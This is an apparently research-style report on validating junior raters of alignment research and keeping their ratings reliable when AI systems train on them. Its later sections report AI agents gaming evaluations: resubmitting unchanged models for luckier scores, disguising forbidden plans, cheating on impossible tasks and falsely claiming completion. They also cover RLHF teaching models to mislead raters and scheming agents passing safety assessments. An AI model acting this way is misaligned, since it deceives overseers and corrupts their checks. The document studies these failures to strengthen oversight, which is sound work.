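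A junior rater can check quoted evidence against the paper, as Jain's raters could check quotations from websites. This works when the abstract contradicts a table or an earlier paper already reports the same result. It does not work when the paper lacks a comparison, because there is nothing to quote, or for most objections about future AI systems, because those rest on argument.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that advice can be guaranteed to help only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. A weaker assistant can still be useful, as Jain's fact-checker was when it supplied quotations, but an organiser cannot rely on it to help.

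The best evidence on AI judgment of experiments is *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026). The team reconstructed experiment plans from leading machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, such as tuning one method more than its rival. They removed the easiest pairs, leaving 1,858. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder plan in both presentation orders for 77.9% of these pairs, compared with 25% by chance.

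AI models are less accurate when they judge a proposal without a sounder version beside it, as a panel usually has to do. When Opus 5 scored each plan separately, it scored the original above the flawed plan only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' reviews often mentioned the relevant issue but treated it as acceptable because the flawed plan was more detailed, disclosed the problem or followed common practice. A junior could easily find the same reasons convincing. People in the study checked whether the flaws were real, but they knew that one plan in each pair was flawed, so their answers do not show how well juniors would do unaided.

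Giving the AI a detailed rubric may not be enough. Lee and colleagues found that their rubrics missed more of the scientists' criticisms on papers where the scientists had more to criticise, so an AI critic that relies on such rubrics may help least with the weakest papers.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare four groups on the same alignment papers: juniors alone, juniors with AI critiques, seniors alone, and the AI alone. It would need papers whose quality is clearer now than when they first appeared. Half could be papers in which a correction, a failed replication or a revision withdrawing the main claim later revealed a serious flaw. The other half could be papers on similar topics whose main result other teams have reproduced. Like a test on early drafts, this would cover only flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

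Published papers may be a source of real errors for testing judges. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes SPOT, a collection of 91 errors in 83 published papers whose authors confirmed them. No AI model tested on SPOT found more than 21.1% of the errors. Models in 2026 found planted errors at far higher rates, but they were newer than the models tested on SPOT. A version for alignment research would need to collect its own cases.

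*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten measurable alignment failures and compares AI researchers with 28 people experienced in technical AI safety. A study could test how well raters judge proposals by having them read two methods from such a project and predict which worked better. The paper warns that its results may not generalise to open-ended research, so accurate predictions would not prove that a rater can judge every kind of alignment proposal.

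The AI must not already know the answers. Ebadian and colleagues found models defending a flawed plan because they thought they remembered the original paper. The organiser should use papers published after the model's training cutoff, or unpublished drafts, and ask human raters whether they recognise any of the material.

Each rater would answer one question per paper, such as "Does the evidence support the claim that this method detects deception?" They would give a probability, name the most serious problem and copy the passage that shows it. The reasons matter because a rater could correctly reject a paper for a fault it does not have. The groups would work as follows:

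| Group | First answer | Before the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors alone | After reading the paper | Reread the paper |
| Juniors with AI critiques | After reading the paper | Read one AI critique and check it against the paper |
| Seniors alone | After reading the paper | Reread the paper |
| AI alone | Gives a probability and its reasons | No human input |

The people working alone should get a second look at what they are rating, because rereading can improve ratings by itself, as it did for Cooper's ratings of conceptual arguments. Everyone should have the same total time. The AI critique should quote passages but omit the verdict, and the model that writes it should also provide the ratings for the AI-alone group.

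A small experiment could use 60 papers, 30 juniors and 10 seniors. Each person would read 12 papers, and each junior would receive critiques for six of them, chosen at random. This would give 180 junior answers with critiques, 180 without, and 120 senior answers. At an hour and a half per paper, the seniors would spend 180 hours in total and the juniors 540.

About 150 answers per condition would be enough to detect an improvement from 60% to 75% if all the answers were independent. They would not be fully independent, because a misleading paper will mislead several people, so the experiment could reliably detect only a somewhat larger effect. The AI would give 60 answers, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That margin would narrow with more papers but not with more raters.

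Suppose the results were 58% for juniors alone, 70% for juniors with critiques, 74% for seniors and 72% for the AI alone. The critiques would close 12 of the 16 points between juniors and seniors, or 75% of the gap, but using the AI's answers directly would close 88%. The organiser would need to check the juniors' accuracy separately on the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. If juniors kept 90% of the AI's right answers and corrected 19% of its wrong ones, their overall accuracy would be 70%. Correcting 30% of the wrong ones would raise it to about 73%, slightly above the AI alone.

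The organiser should also compare juniors' early papers with their later ones, since the help that Jain's raters received stopped working as those raters improved. The organiser should report results separately for each type of question, because juniors with critiques might match seniors at spotting a faulty comparison and still do much worse at predicting which method will work.

The share of the gap closed is unstable when seniors are only slightly more accurate than unaided juniors. If juniors score 60% and seniors 65%, a three-point error in the assisted score changes the share by 60 percentage points. The organiser should therefore report all four accuracy figures as well as the share. If seniors are no more accurate than juniors, there is no gap to close, and the organiser should choose raters by their accuracy on the test papers instead of their rank.

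## Validating junior raters when senior experts disagree

When an organiser scores juniors by their agreement with senior experts, disagreement among the seniors limits how high any junior can score. The organiser therefore needs to know how closely the seniors agree with each other.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has measured this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the second, from 2021. The last column shows what would happen if both 2021 committees had accepted papers at random:

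| | 2014 | 2021 | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 | |
| Committees reached different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if a different committee had reviewed the submissions. In 2021, two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions, a kappa of about 0.35. A junior rater who matched one committee's decisions 77% of the time, while accepting about as many papers, would have done as well as the other committee.

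Many of these disagreements were mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement, such as a rejection by one committee and a hesitant acceptance by the other, the share of conflicting decisions fell from 23% to 16%. They also showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the leaders said the paper was borderline, with no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own decision, and in just 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

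Some disagreements arose because one committee made a mistake, such as missing an incorrect proof that the other found. A junior rater who spotted the error would look wrong to an organiser who had only the verdict of the committee that missed it.

The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A panel that chooses a few alignment proposals from a large pool has a similar task, so it should expect its senior experts to disagree about many of the winners.

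### Agreement among grant reviewers

Proposals may be even harder to agree on than finished papers. In *TASTE*, alignment researchers' preferences between proposals matched little more often than chance unless they were very confident. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found something similar at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The study had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications and concluded that the result depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a member of the team, who explained that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

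The study's estimate of agreement was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) warn in *When zero may not be zero* against concluding from this that grant review is arbitrary, because NIH had already funded all 25 applications. Leaving out weak applications lowers measured agreement because the remaining ones differ less in quality. Suppose quality differences that all reviewers recognise add a variance of 1 to the scores, and reviewers' personal opinions add 1.5. Two reviewers' scores then correlate at 1 / 2.5, or 0.4. If shortlisting cuts the first variance to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25 / 1.75, or about 0.14, even though the reviewers are no worse.

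Erosheva and colleagues found reliabilities above 0.6 in two sets of grant data when they included the full range of applications. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications as reviewers in general see them. These figures are probably for the average score of about three reviewers, since the single-reviewer reliabilities in the earlier studies they list are all 0.41 or lower.

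*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, so the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Panels with more reviewers from the youngest fifth did not disagree noticeably more. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, possibly because they received harder applications or noticed more to argue about. Correcting for each reviewer's general leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so most of the disagreement was about particular applications.

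### The agreement ceiling

The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement with experts that any rater could reach. To calculate it, we treat each senior's score as the sum of a judgment that all the seniors share and a personal part that differs between seniors. We scale the scores to have variance 1. If two seniors' scores correlate at r and their personal parts are independent, the shared judgment has variance r and the personal part has variance 1 − r.

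A perfect rater would report the shared judgment exactly. This rater's scores would have a standard deviation of √r, a senior's would have a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance would be r, so the correlation would be r / √r, or √r. If r is 0.4, the perfect rater correlates at only 0.63 with any one senior.

Averaging several seniors raises the ceiling because their personal parts partly cancel out. For the mean of k seniors,

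ceiling = √(r / (r + (1 − r)/k)).

| Correlation between two seniors | Ceiling against 1 senior | Against the mean of 2 | Against the mean of 4 | Against the mean of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Suppose a junior's scores correlate at 0.5 with the mean of four seniors, whose scores correlate with each other at 0.4. A rater who perfectly tracked the seniors' shared judgment would correlate with that mean at about 0.85. Dividing 0.5 by this ceiling gives about 0.59, an estimate of the junior's correlation with the shared judgment. A typical single senior correlates with it at about 0.63, so the junior is nearly as good as one senior. The average of two such juniors would correlate with it at about 0.72, better than one senior, provided the juniors' errors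 are uncorrelated.

It is unclear which row of the table fits machine learning papers. Cortes and Lawrence split the 2014 scores into similar parts and estimated that half of the variation left after correcting for leniency was shared, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers. They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores, but averages should agree more closely than individual scores. If single reviewers correlated at 0.50, averages of three would correlate at about 0.75.

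The 2021 committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before the discussion with authors, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between two individual reviewers. The 2014 estimate may be higher because reviewers on the same committee had influenced each other. If so, 0.3 is the safer assumption. It is also close to the upper end of the Norwegian figures.

The correction's main assumption is that the raters' errors are independent. If a junior trained under one of the seniors and picked up that person's dislikes, the two will agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, and the corrected correlation will be too high. It can exceed 1, which should make the organiser suspicious, although a small sample can also cause this. Raters who consult AI models may have the same problem, since AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms far more often than people do.

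The calculation also assumes that the seniors share one underlying judgment. If they belong to two schools of thought that favour different work, their average rating may match neither school's view. In that case, the organiser should calculate agreement within and between the schools before combining their ratings.

### Comparing juniors with held-out seniors

The organiser can avoid some of these assumptions by comparing juniors with seniors in the same way that seniors are compared with each other. At least four seniors, ideally from different schools, rate a random sample of the work the panel will receive. The sample should include weak papers, because all raters would agree less with each other on a shortlist. The juniors rate the same sample, with the same instructions and the same amount of time.

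Raters, junior or senior, should not see or discuss each other's ratings before giving their own. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement among NIH reviewers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Discussion raised agreement from 0.08 among individual reviewers to 0.67 within panels, but agreement between panels afterwards was −0.05. Each panel had reached its own consensus, so a junior who had sat in on one panel's discussion would seem to agree well with seniors in general but would agree only with the seniors on that panel.

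The organiser then leaves out one senior at a time and correlates that person's scores, and each junior's, with the average of the other three seniors. With four seniors who correlate at 0.4, the left-out senior's correlation should be about 0.52 on average, and that of the junior from the earlier example about 0.48. Comparing the junior with all four seniors would give 0.50 and make the gap look smaller than it is, because an average of four is more reliable than an average of three.

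### The alternative annotator test

These comparisons still leave the organiser to decide how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule. They designed it to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators, but the same arithmetic works for a junior. It needs at least three seniors and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items that several of them have rated:

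1. Leave out one senior. For each item, calculate how closely the junior's rating matches those of the remaining seniors, and how closely the left-out senior's does.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the junior does at least as well as the left-out senior, and the share on which the senior does at least as well as the junior. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the junior's share is greater than the senior's share minus an allowance, ε, for the senior's higher cost. Calderon and colleagues used an ε of 0.2 for experts.
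4. Repeat this for every senior, and correct the results for having run several tests.
5. The junior passes by beating at least half of the seniors in this sense.

Suppose four seniors and a junior rate 80 papers. Compared with one left-out senior, the junior matches the other three seniors better on 15 papers, equally well on 45 and worse on 20. The junior therefore does at least as well as the left-out senior on 60 papers (75%), and the senior does at least as well as the junior on 65 (81%). The junior is six percentage points behind, well within the allowance of 20, with a p-value of about 0.03. But the correction for four tests requires a p-value of 0.024 or less even if all four results are equally good, so the junior fails. With 150 papers and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.006, and the junior would pass if the other comparisons went similarly.

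A junior who passes may still be slightly worse than a senior, because the allowance, ε, is deliberately set to admit a slightly worse rater who costs less. An organiser whose ratings could affect the release of a dangerous system should choose a smaller ε. Calderon and colleagues point out that even a good candidate may fail when the seniors disagree a lot, because it is then hard to establish who matches them better.

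An organiser with only one senior can use a variant that tests whether the junior matches the senior better than other non-experts do. This test is easy to pass if the other non-experts are careless, so the organiser should report who they were and how well they agreed. If the seniors have not all rated the same papers, the organiser can instead use *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether agreement across all the ratings stays about as high with the substitute as it was among the humans.

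### Checking each type of question

A rater can pass on one type of question and fail on another. Calderon and colleagues tried six language models from 2024 on ten sets of ratings. All the models tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but did poorly on shape. When the models rated summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. A single overall result would have hidden these differences, so a panel should run the test separately for each question its juniors will answer.

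The ceiling on a junior rater's agreement with senior experts also differs between questions. At NeurIPS in 2014, the two committees' average quality scores correlated at 0.55, but their judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated at only 0.27. Reviewers could answer the impact question only yes or no, which probably lowered the second figure. A perfect rater could correlate with one committee's average at about 0.74 on quality and 0.52 on impact. A junior rater who correlated at 0.45 on both would be much closer to the ceiling on impact. Because that ceiling is so low, agreement with a committee is weak evidence of who judges impact well.

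Agreement can vary with the quality of the work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* measured how often pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether an application met a hypothetical funding cut-off. They agreed in 81–82% of cases for the weaker applications, but in only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than pairs with less. The strict cut-off explains part of the difference, since few applications meet it and a small difference in score can put one below it. Still, a junior rater who agrees with senior experts about weak papers may disagree with them about strong ones, and a sample of mostly weak papers would hide this.

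The organiser should also calculate agreement within each research area. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR. In 2026, among papers with an average score near 5, acceptance rates typically differed by about six percentage points between two topics. The same score apparently led to different decisions in different areas, although the study cannot show why. If seniors and juniors on an alignment panel both score interpretability papers higher than theory papers, their scores will correlate across the whole sample even if the juniors cannot tell a good interpretability paper from a bad one.

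### The sample a panel needs

Small differences in agreement take a lot of data to detect. Suppose seniors agree with each other on 77% of choices between two proposals, the figure that TASTE estimated for clear cases, and juniors agree with seniors on 70%. The formula used earlier to compare detection rates for planted errors gives

n = 7.84 × (0.77 × 0.23 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.07²,

or about 620 comparisons per group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. TASTE's final benchmark had 92 pairs, which would leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 77% even if all the pairs were independent.

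To show instead that juniors are about as good as seniors, the organiser has to choose the largest shortfall the panel could tolerate and collect enough data to rule out anything bigger:

| Aim | Comparisons per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a gap between 77% and 60% | About 115 |
| Detect a gap between 77% and 65% | About 220 |
| Detect a gap between 77% and 70% | About 620 |
| Rule out a shortfall of 10 points, if both groups truly score 77% | About 220 |
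| Rule out a shortfall of 7 points, if both groups truly score 77% | About 450 |

The last two rows use a one-sided 5% test. All the figures assume that the comparisons are independent, but 30 proposals can form 435 pairs, and one confusing proposal would affect 29 of them. The organiser can get a more realistic margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of the proposals and raters, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference each time.

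Correlations are imprecise too. With 100 papers, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.63. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.85 gives a corrected range of 0.39 to 0.74, which doesn't account for uncertainty in the ceiling. This junior's ratings clearly reflect something the seniors share, but the junior could be better or much worse than a typical senior, whose corrected correlation is 0.63.

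The time seniors need to spend depends mostly on how long each item takes to rate. Four seniors who spend an hour and a half on each of 100 papers would need 600 hours in total. If they spend six minutes on each of 100 short proposals, as in TASTE, they would need 40. The organiser can reuse the seniors' ratings for every later group of juniors, as long as nobody leaks them and the field has not changed too much.

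### Agreement on a shared mistake

High agreement among raters does not show that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. The committees would agree, but their choices would be poor.

The agreement ceiling counts such a mistake as part of the seniors' shared judgment. Suppose two seniors correlate at 0.4 because they both recognise quality, which accounts for 25% of the variation in their scores, and both overrate papers from famous labs, which accounts for another 15%. Assume that fame has nothing to do with quality in this sample. Three juniors rate the same papers, and their correlations with the mean of four seniors would be:

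| What the junior judges | Correlation with the seniors |
|---|---|
| Quality and the lab's fame, weighted as the seniors weight them | 0.85 |
| Quality only | 0.67 |
| The lab's fame only | 0.52 |

The junior who judges quality best scores lower than the one who copies the seniors' bias. The third junior, who ignores the research completely, still scores slightly higher than the junior who got 0.5 in the earlier example. Hiding the authors' names would remove this bias, but not a shared belief about which experiments are convincing.

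The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal candidate under their test always gives the majority verdict or the average score, so a junior could approach this ideal by learning to predict what seniors will say. Kim, Yoon and colleagues point out that two reviews can make the same recommendation while identifying entirely different problems. Reading the written reasons therefore helps somewhat, although a junior can copy seniors' reasons as well as their scores.

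### Checking against outcomes

To find shared mistakes, the organiser needs evidence that does not come from the seniors' opinions. Planted errors provide some of this evidence for technical checking. For broader judgments, raters can predict the results of replications and other experiments, or judge older papers whose flaws were discovered later.

Testing every prediction by experiment would be expensive, but the organiser can compare juniors with seniors by testing only the predictions on which they disagree. Suppose the juniors' majority and the seniors' majority each predict whether 200 results will replicate, and they agree on 150. Those 150 can't show which group is more accurate, because both are right or both are wrong on each one. On the other 50, exactly one group is right. If the seniors are right on 30 and the juniors on 20, the seniors are five percentage points more accurate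 overall, although a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if the groups were equally accurate. The organiser should also test a random sample of the predictions on which the groups agree, because mistakes they share can only be found there.

Outcomes that are easy to collect may measure the wrong thing. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' quality scores with the papers' citations. The correlation was 0.05 for accepted papers, which could be chance, and 0.22 for rejected ones. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones, though the accepted papers' narrower range of scores would also lower their correlation. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports a similar problem in funding. A junior rater who disagrees with seniors but predicts citations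 well may only be good at spotting popular topics.

Replications are better evidence of soundness, but teams tend to repeat results that are prominent or cheap to test, so the organiser should choose at random which results to repeat. Claims about AI systems that do not exist yet have no outcomes to check. For these, the organiser can still look for juniors whose ratings agree with those of seniors from rival schools, because those seniors are less likely to share a mistake. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

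## Keeping ratings reliable when AI systems are trained on them

Validation shows only that a panel can judge the outputs in its test sample. Using the panel's ratings as a reward signal changes the mistakes the AI system makes. Training makes outputs that raters approve more common, whether or not the raters were right, so it tends to remove the flaws they notice and preserve or spread the ones they overlook. Junior raters can then miss a much larger share of the flaws even if they work as carefully as before.

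### How training changes the mistakes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias is anything that raises the score without improving the work, such as length or flattery. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias instead of the quality. Human raters' scores also combine quality, bias and noise, and adding more raters reduces the noise but not a bias they share.

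Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 research outputs, of which 200 are flawed. Juniors catch 95% of obvious flaws, such as an abstract that contradicts a table, and 20% of subtle ones, such as a test that the method could not have failed. Training might change the mix of flaws like this:

| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Flaws caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 160 | 40 | 152 + 8 = 160 | 80% |
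| After training | 80 | 120 | 76 + 24 = 100 | 50% |

The junior raters catch each type of flaw as reliably as before, but they now miss 100 flawed outputs instead of 40.

The detection rate can fall even when fewer flawed outputs get through. If training had left 40 flaws of each type, the rate would have fallen to 58%, but only 34 flawed outputs would have got through. The organiser should therefore track how much of the approved work is flawed. Elasky and colleagues also consider wrong approvals the most important errors in training, because they reward invalid solutions. In their experiments, AI critics wrongly endorsed 7% to 20% of the proposed solutions.

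### The 2024 experiment on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two different reward models to train one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

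The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Approval rose in every setting, while correctness barely improved:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
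| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented or selected evidence more persuasively, and their programs were harder to read but still passed the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort does not explain the students' mistakes. Models the team trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

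In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. The code truncated the stories so much that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

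Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving the full stories to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy was close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the original result seems to depend on details of the setup. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study.

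Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that common training software often cuts off long texts. They had hidden the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that well-run training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues still accept the general risk and note that it has occurred in real products trained on users' feedback. The cut stories also suggest that if a panel's juniors read only a summary, or a reward model trained on their ratings has no access to the code and data, the AI system is rewarded more for writing a persuasive summary than for doing sound work.

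### The argument of Bowkis and colleagues

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argued in May 2026 that automated alignment research could go wrong in this way even if no AI system were trying to sabotage it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Automated alignment research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. An agent that passes then helps to assess its successor.
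2. To make this estimate, someone has to judge what proxies reveal about the agent and combine the results of many studies. Both tasks are hard to supervise.
3. Agents that learn these tasks from flawed human judgments will make mistakes that human reviewers also miss.
4. Reviewers will find these mistakes harder to spot than those of human researchers.
5. Developers might release a dangerous agent before later results expose these mistakes.
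6. Agents must therefore do these tasks well the first time, and training on human approval cannot ensure that they will.

The fourth step matters most for a panel, because human research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals to the model under test what the experimenters are looking for. Agents may also produce more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may be too difficult to follow.

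The remaining reason is that agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, which makes their results harder to combine. The ten papers that share an unproven assumption can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a reader begins with a 50% estimate that the new agent is scheming, and each favourable result is twice as likely if it is not. Ten independent results would reduce the estimate to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test as easily as a safe one. The estimate would then fall only to about 9%, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it further.

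Even if juniors rated all of those papers correctly, the safety assessment would be far too optimistic. Someone also has to look for assumptions the papers share, because ratings of individual papers don't cover them.

Bowkis and colleagues expect that choosing and training judges carefully, giving them better interfaces and structuring their deliberation would help but not be enough, because the limits of human judgment would remain. Dividing the work helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but some parts will still need expert judgment. Existing methods for recombining the answers also do not account for shared errors.

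### Replies to the argument

Nobody has measured how often such hidden errors occur in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests as evidence that current systems produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors of this kind are still easy to catch, so these figures support their claim that AI systems produce misleading work more strongly than their claim that reviewers will miss it.

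The philosopher Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he proposes starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using large amounts of it to help automate the more conceptual work. He also compares experimental alignment research to normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. But *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that the most direct test of an AI system is often the least safe, so some experiments will have to leave the main question unanswered.

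Readers' scepticism does not protect the training process, because the system receives the full reward for each approved output however sceptical its readers are. Scepticism could protect a reader who decides whether to release a system. Someone who knows that AI research contains hidden errors might discount it, and so learn less from each paper but avoid becoming badly overconfident. However, a reader who discounts each paper separately may still underestimate the effect of an assumption that the papers share.

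### Measurable proxies in place of ratings

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tests AI agents on the kind of work that Carlsmith would automate first. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, it calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed.

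The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 53%. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving its results on only the easiest test.

The agents never saw the test questions, and an additional test was hidden from them entirely. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and an AI monitor checked that the code matched the description.

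The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. But when agents optimised a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Similarly, if AI systems are optimised for ratings from a panel of juniors with the same training and habits, the improvement may not carry over to other raters.

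The agents also beat experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had only one, so the comparison does not show that the agents have better judgment.

Tests still rely on judgment, because people choose them and AI models grade some of the answers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, calls the benchmark used to judge fixes "objective". The later version calls the benchmarks "pre-specified", which is more accurate, and drops "Reliably" from the title. The method also works only for failures that someone already knows how to measure. Where good tests exist, senior experts can spend their time checking them instead of rating every output.

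Agents tried to exploit even these tests. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a test in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. Resubmission would also work against a panel. If juniors miss 20% of flaws at random, a flawed output submitted five times has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The organiser should therefore keep the first rating unless the work has really changed.

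### Audits, escalation and revalidation

For research without a good test, seniors should regularly audit a random sample of the work that juniors have passed. If seniors chose only suspicious-looking outputs, they would miss flaws in work that looks sound, and these are the flaws that training is most likely to favour. Seniors should also read every output that could directly affect an AI system's release, but the organiser should count these separately from the random sample.

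The organiser can also have two juniors rate each output and send their disagreements to a senior. In the earlier example, the juniors would disagree about 46 of the 200 flawed outputs after training. If each junior independently flagged 30% of the 800 sound outputs by mistake, they would also disagree about 336 of those. A senior who spent an hour and a half on each of the 382 disagreements would need 573 hours. If the juniors marked the passage they disagreed about in each output and the senior needed only ten minutes per output, the total would be about 64 hours.

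Even then, both juniors would pass 77 of the flawed outputs, because neither is good at spotting subtle flaws. Two AI judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI models judged whether agents had taken planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and agreed in 93.6% of cases. People labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases. The models agreed on 23 of these, and their verdict matched the human label in 18. Random audits are therefore still needed alongside escalation.

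Juniors should also escalate work they are unsure about and say which step they cannot judge. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so seniors should audit confident approvals as often as hesitant ones.

After each major round of training, the panel needs to repeat its initial validation on outputs from the newest version of the system. Old test papers can show whether juniors have become less careful, but not whether the system has learned to make a new kind of mistake. The organiser can add flaws found in recent audits to the planted errors in the next test, and use other examples of the same flaws to teach the juniors.

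The AI system should not train on every audit result, because it could then also learn what convinces the seniors. In Anthropic's study, the team used the hidden test to choose which methods to examine further, so that test no longer gave an independent check on the choice. They instead checked it with Petri, an automated audit of a model's behaviour, which they had not used in the selection. A panel could similarly use half of its audit results to correct rewards and keep the other half only for measuring how well it is doing.

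### A worked audit

In the earlier example, training reduced the juniors' detection rate from 80% to 50%. If they wrongly flag 30% of sound outputs both before and after training, an audit of 60 passed outputs should find:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs passed | 560 | 560 |
| Flawed outputs passed | 40 | 100 |
| All outputs passed | 600 | 660 |
| Share of passed outputs that are flawed | 6.7% | 15.2% |
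| Flaws expected in an audit of 60 | 4.0 | 9.1 |

The approval rate has risen from 60% to 66%, but the system still produces 200 flawed outputs. An organiser who looked only at approvals would think the system had improved.

One audit of 60 will probably reveal the change. If the organiser investigates whenever an audit finds eight or more flaws, the chance of an investigation would be about 72% after the change and about 4% if nothing had changed. Lowering the threshold to seven flaws would raise the chance of noticing the change to 84%, but would also raise the chance of a false alarm to 9%.

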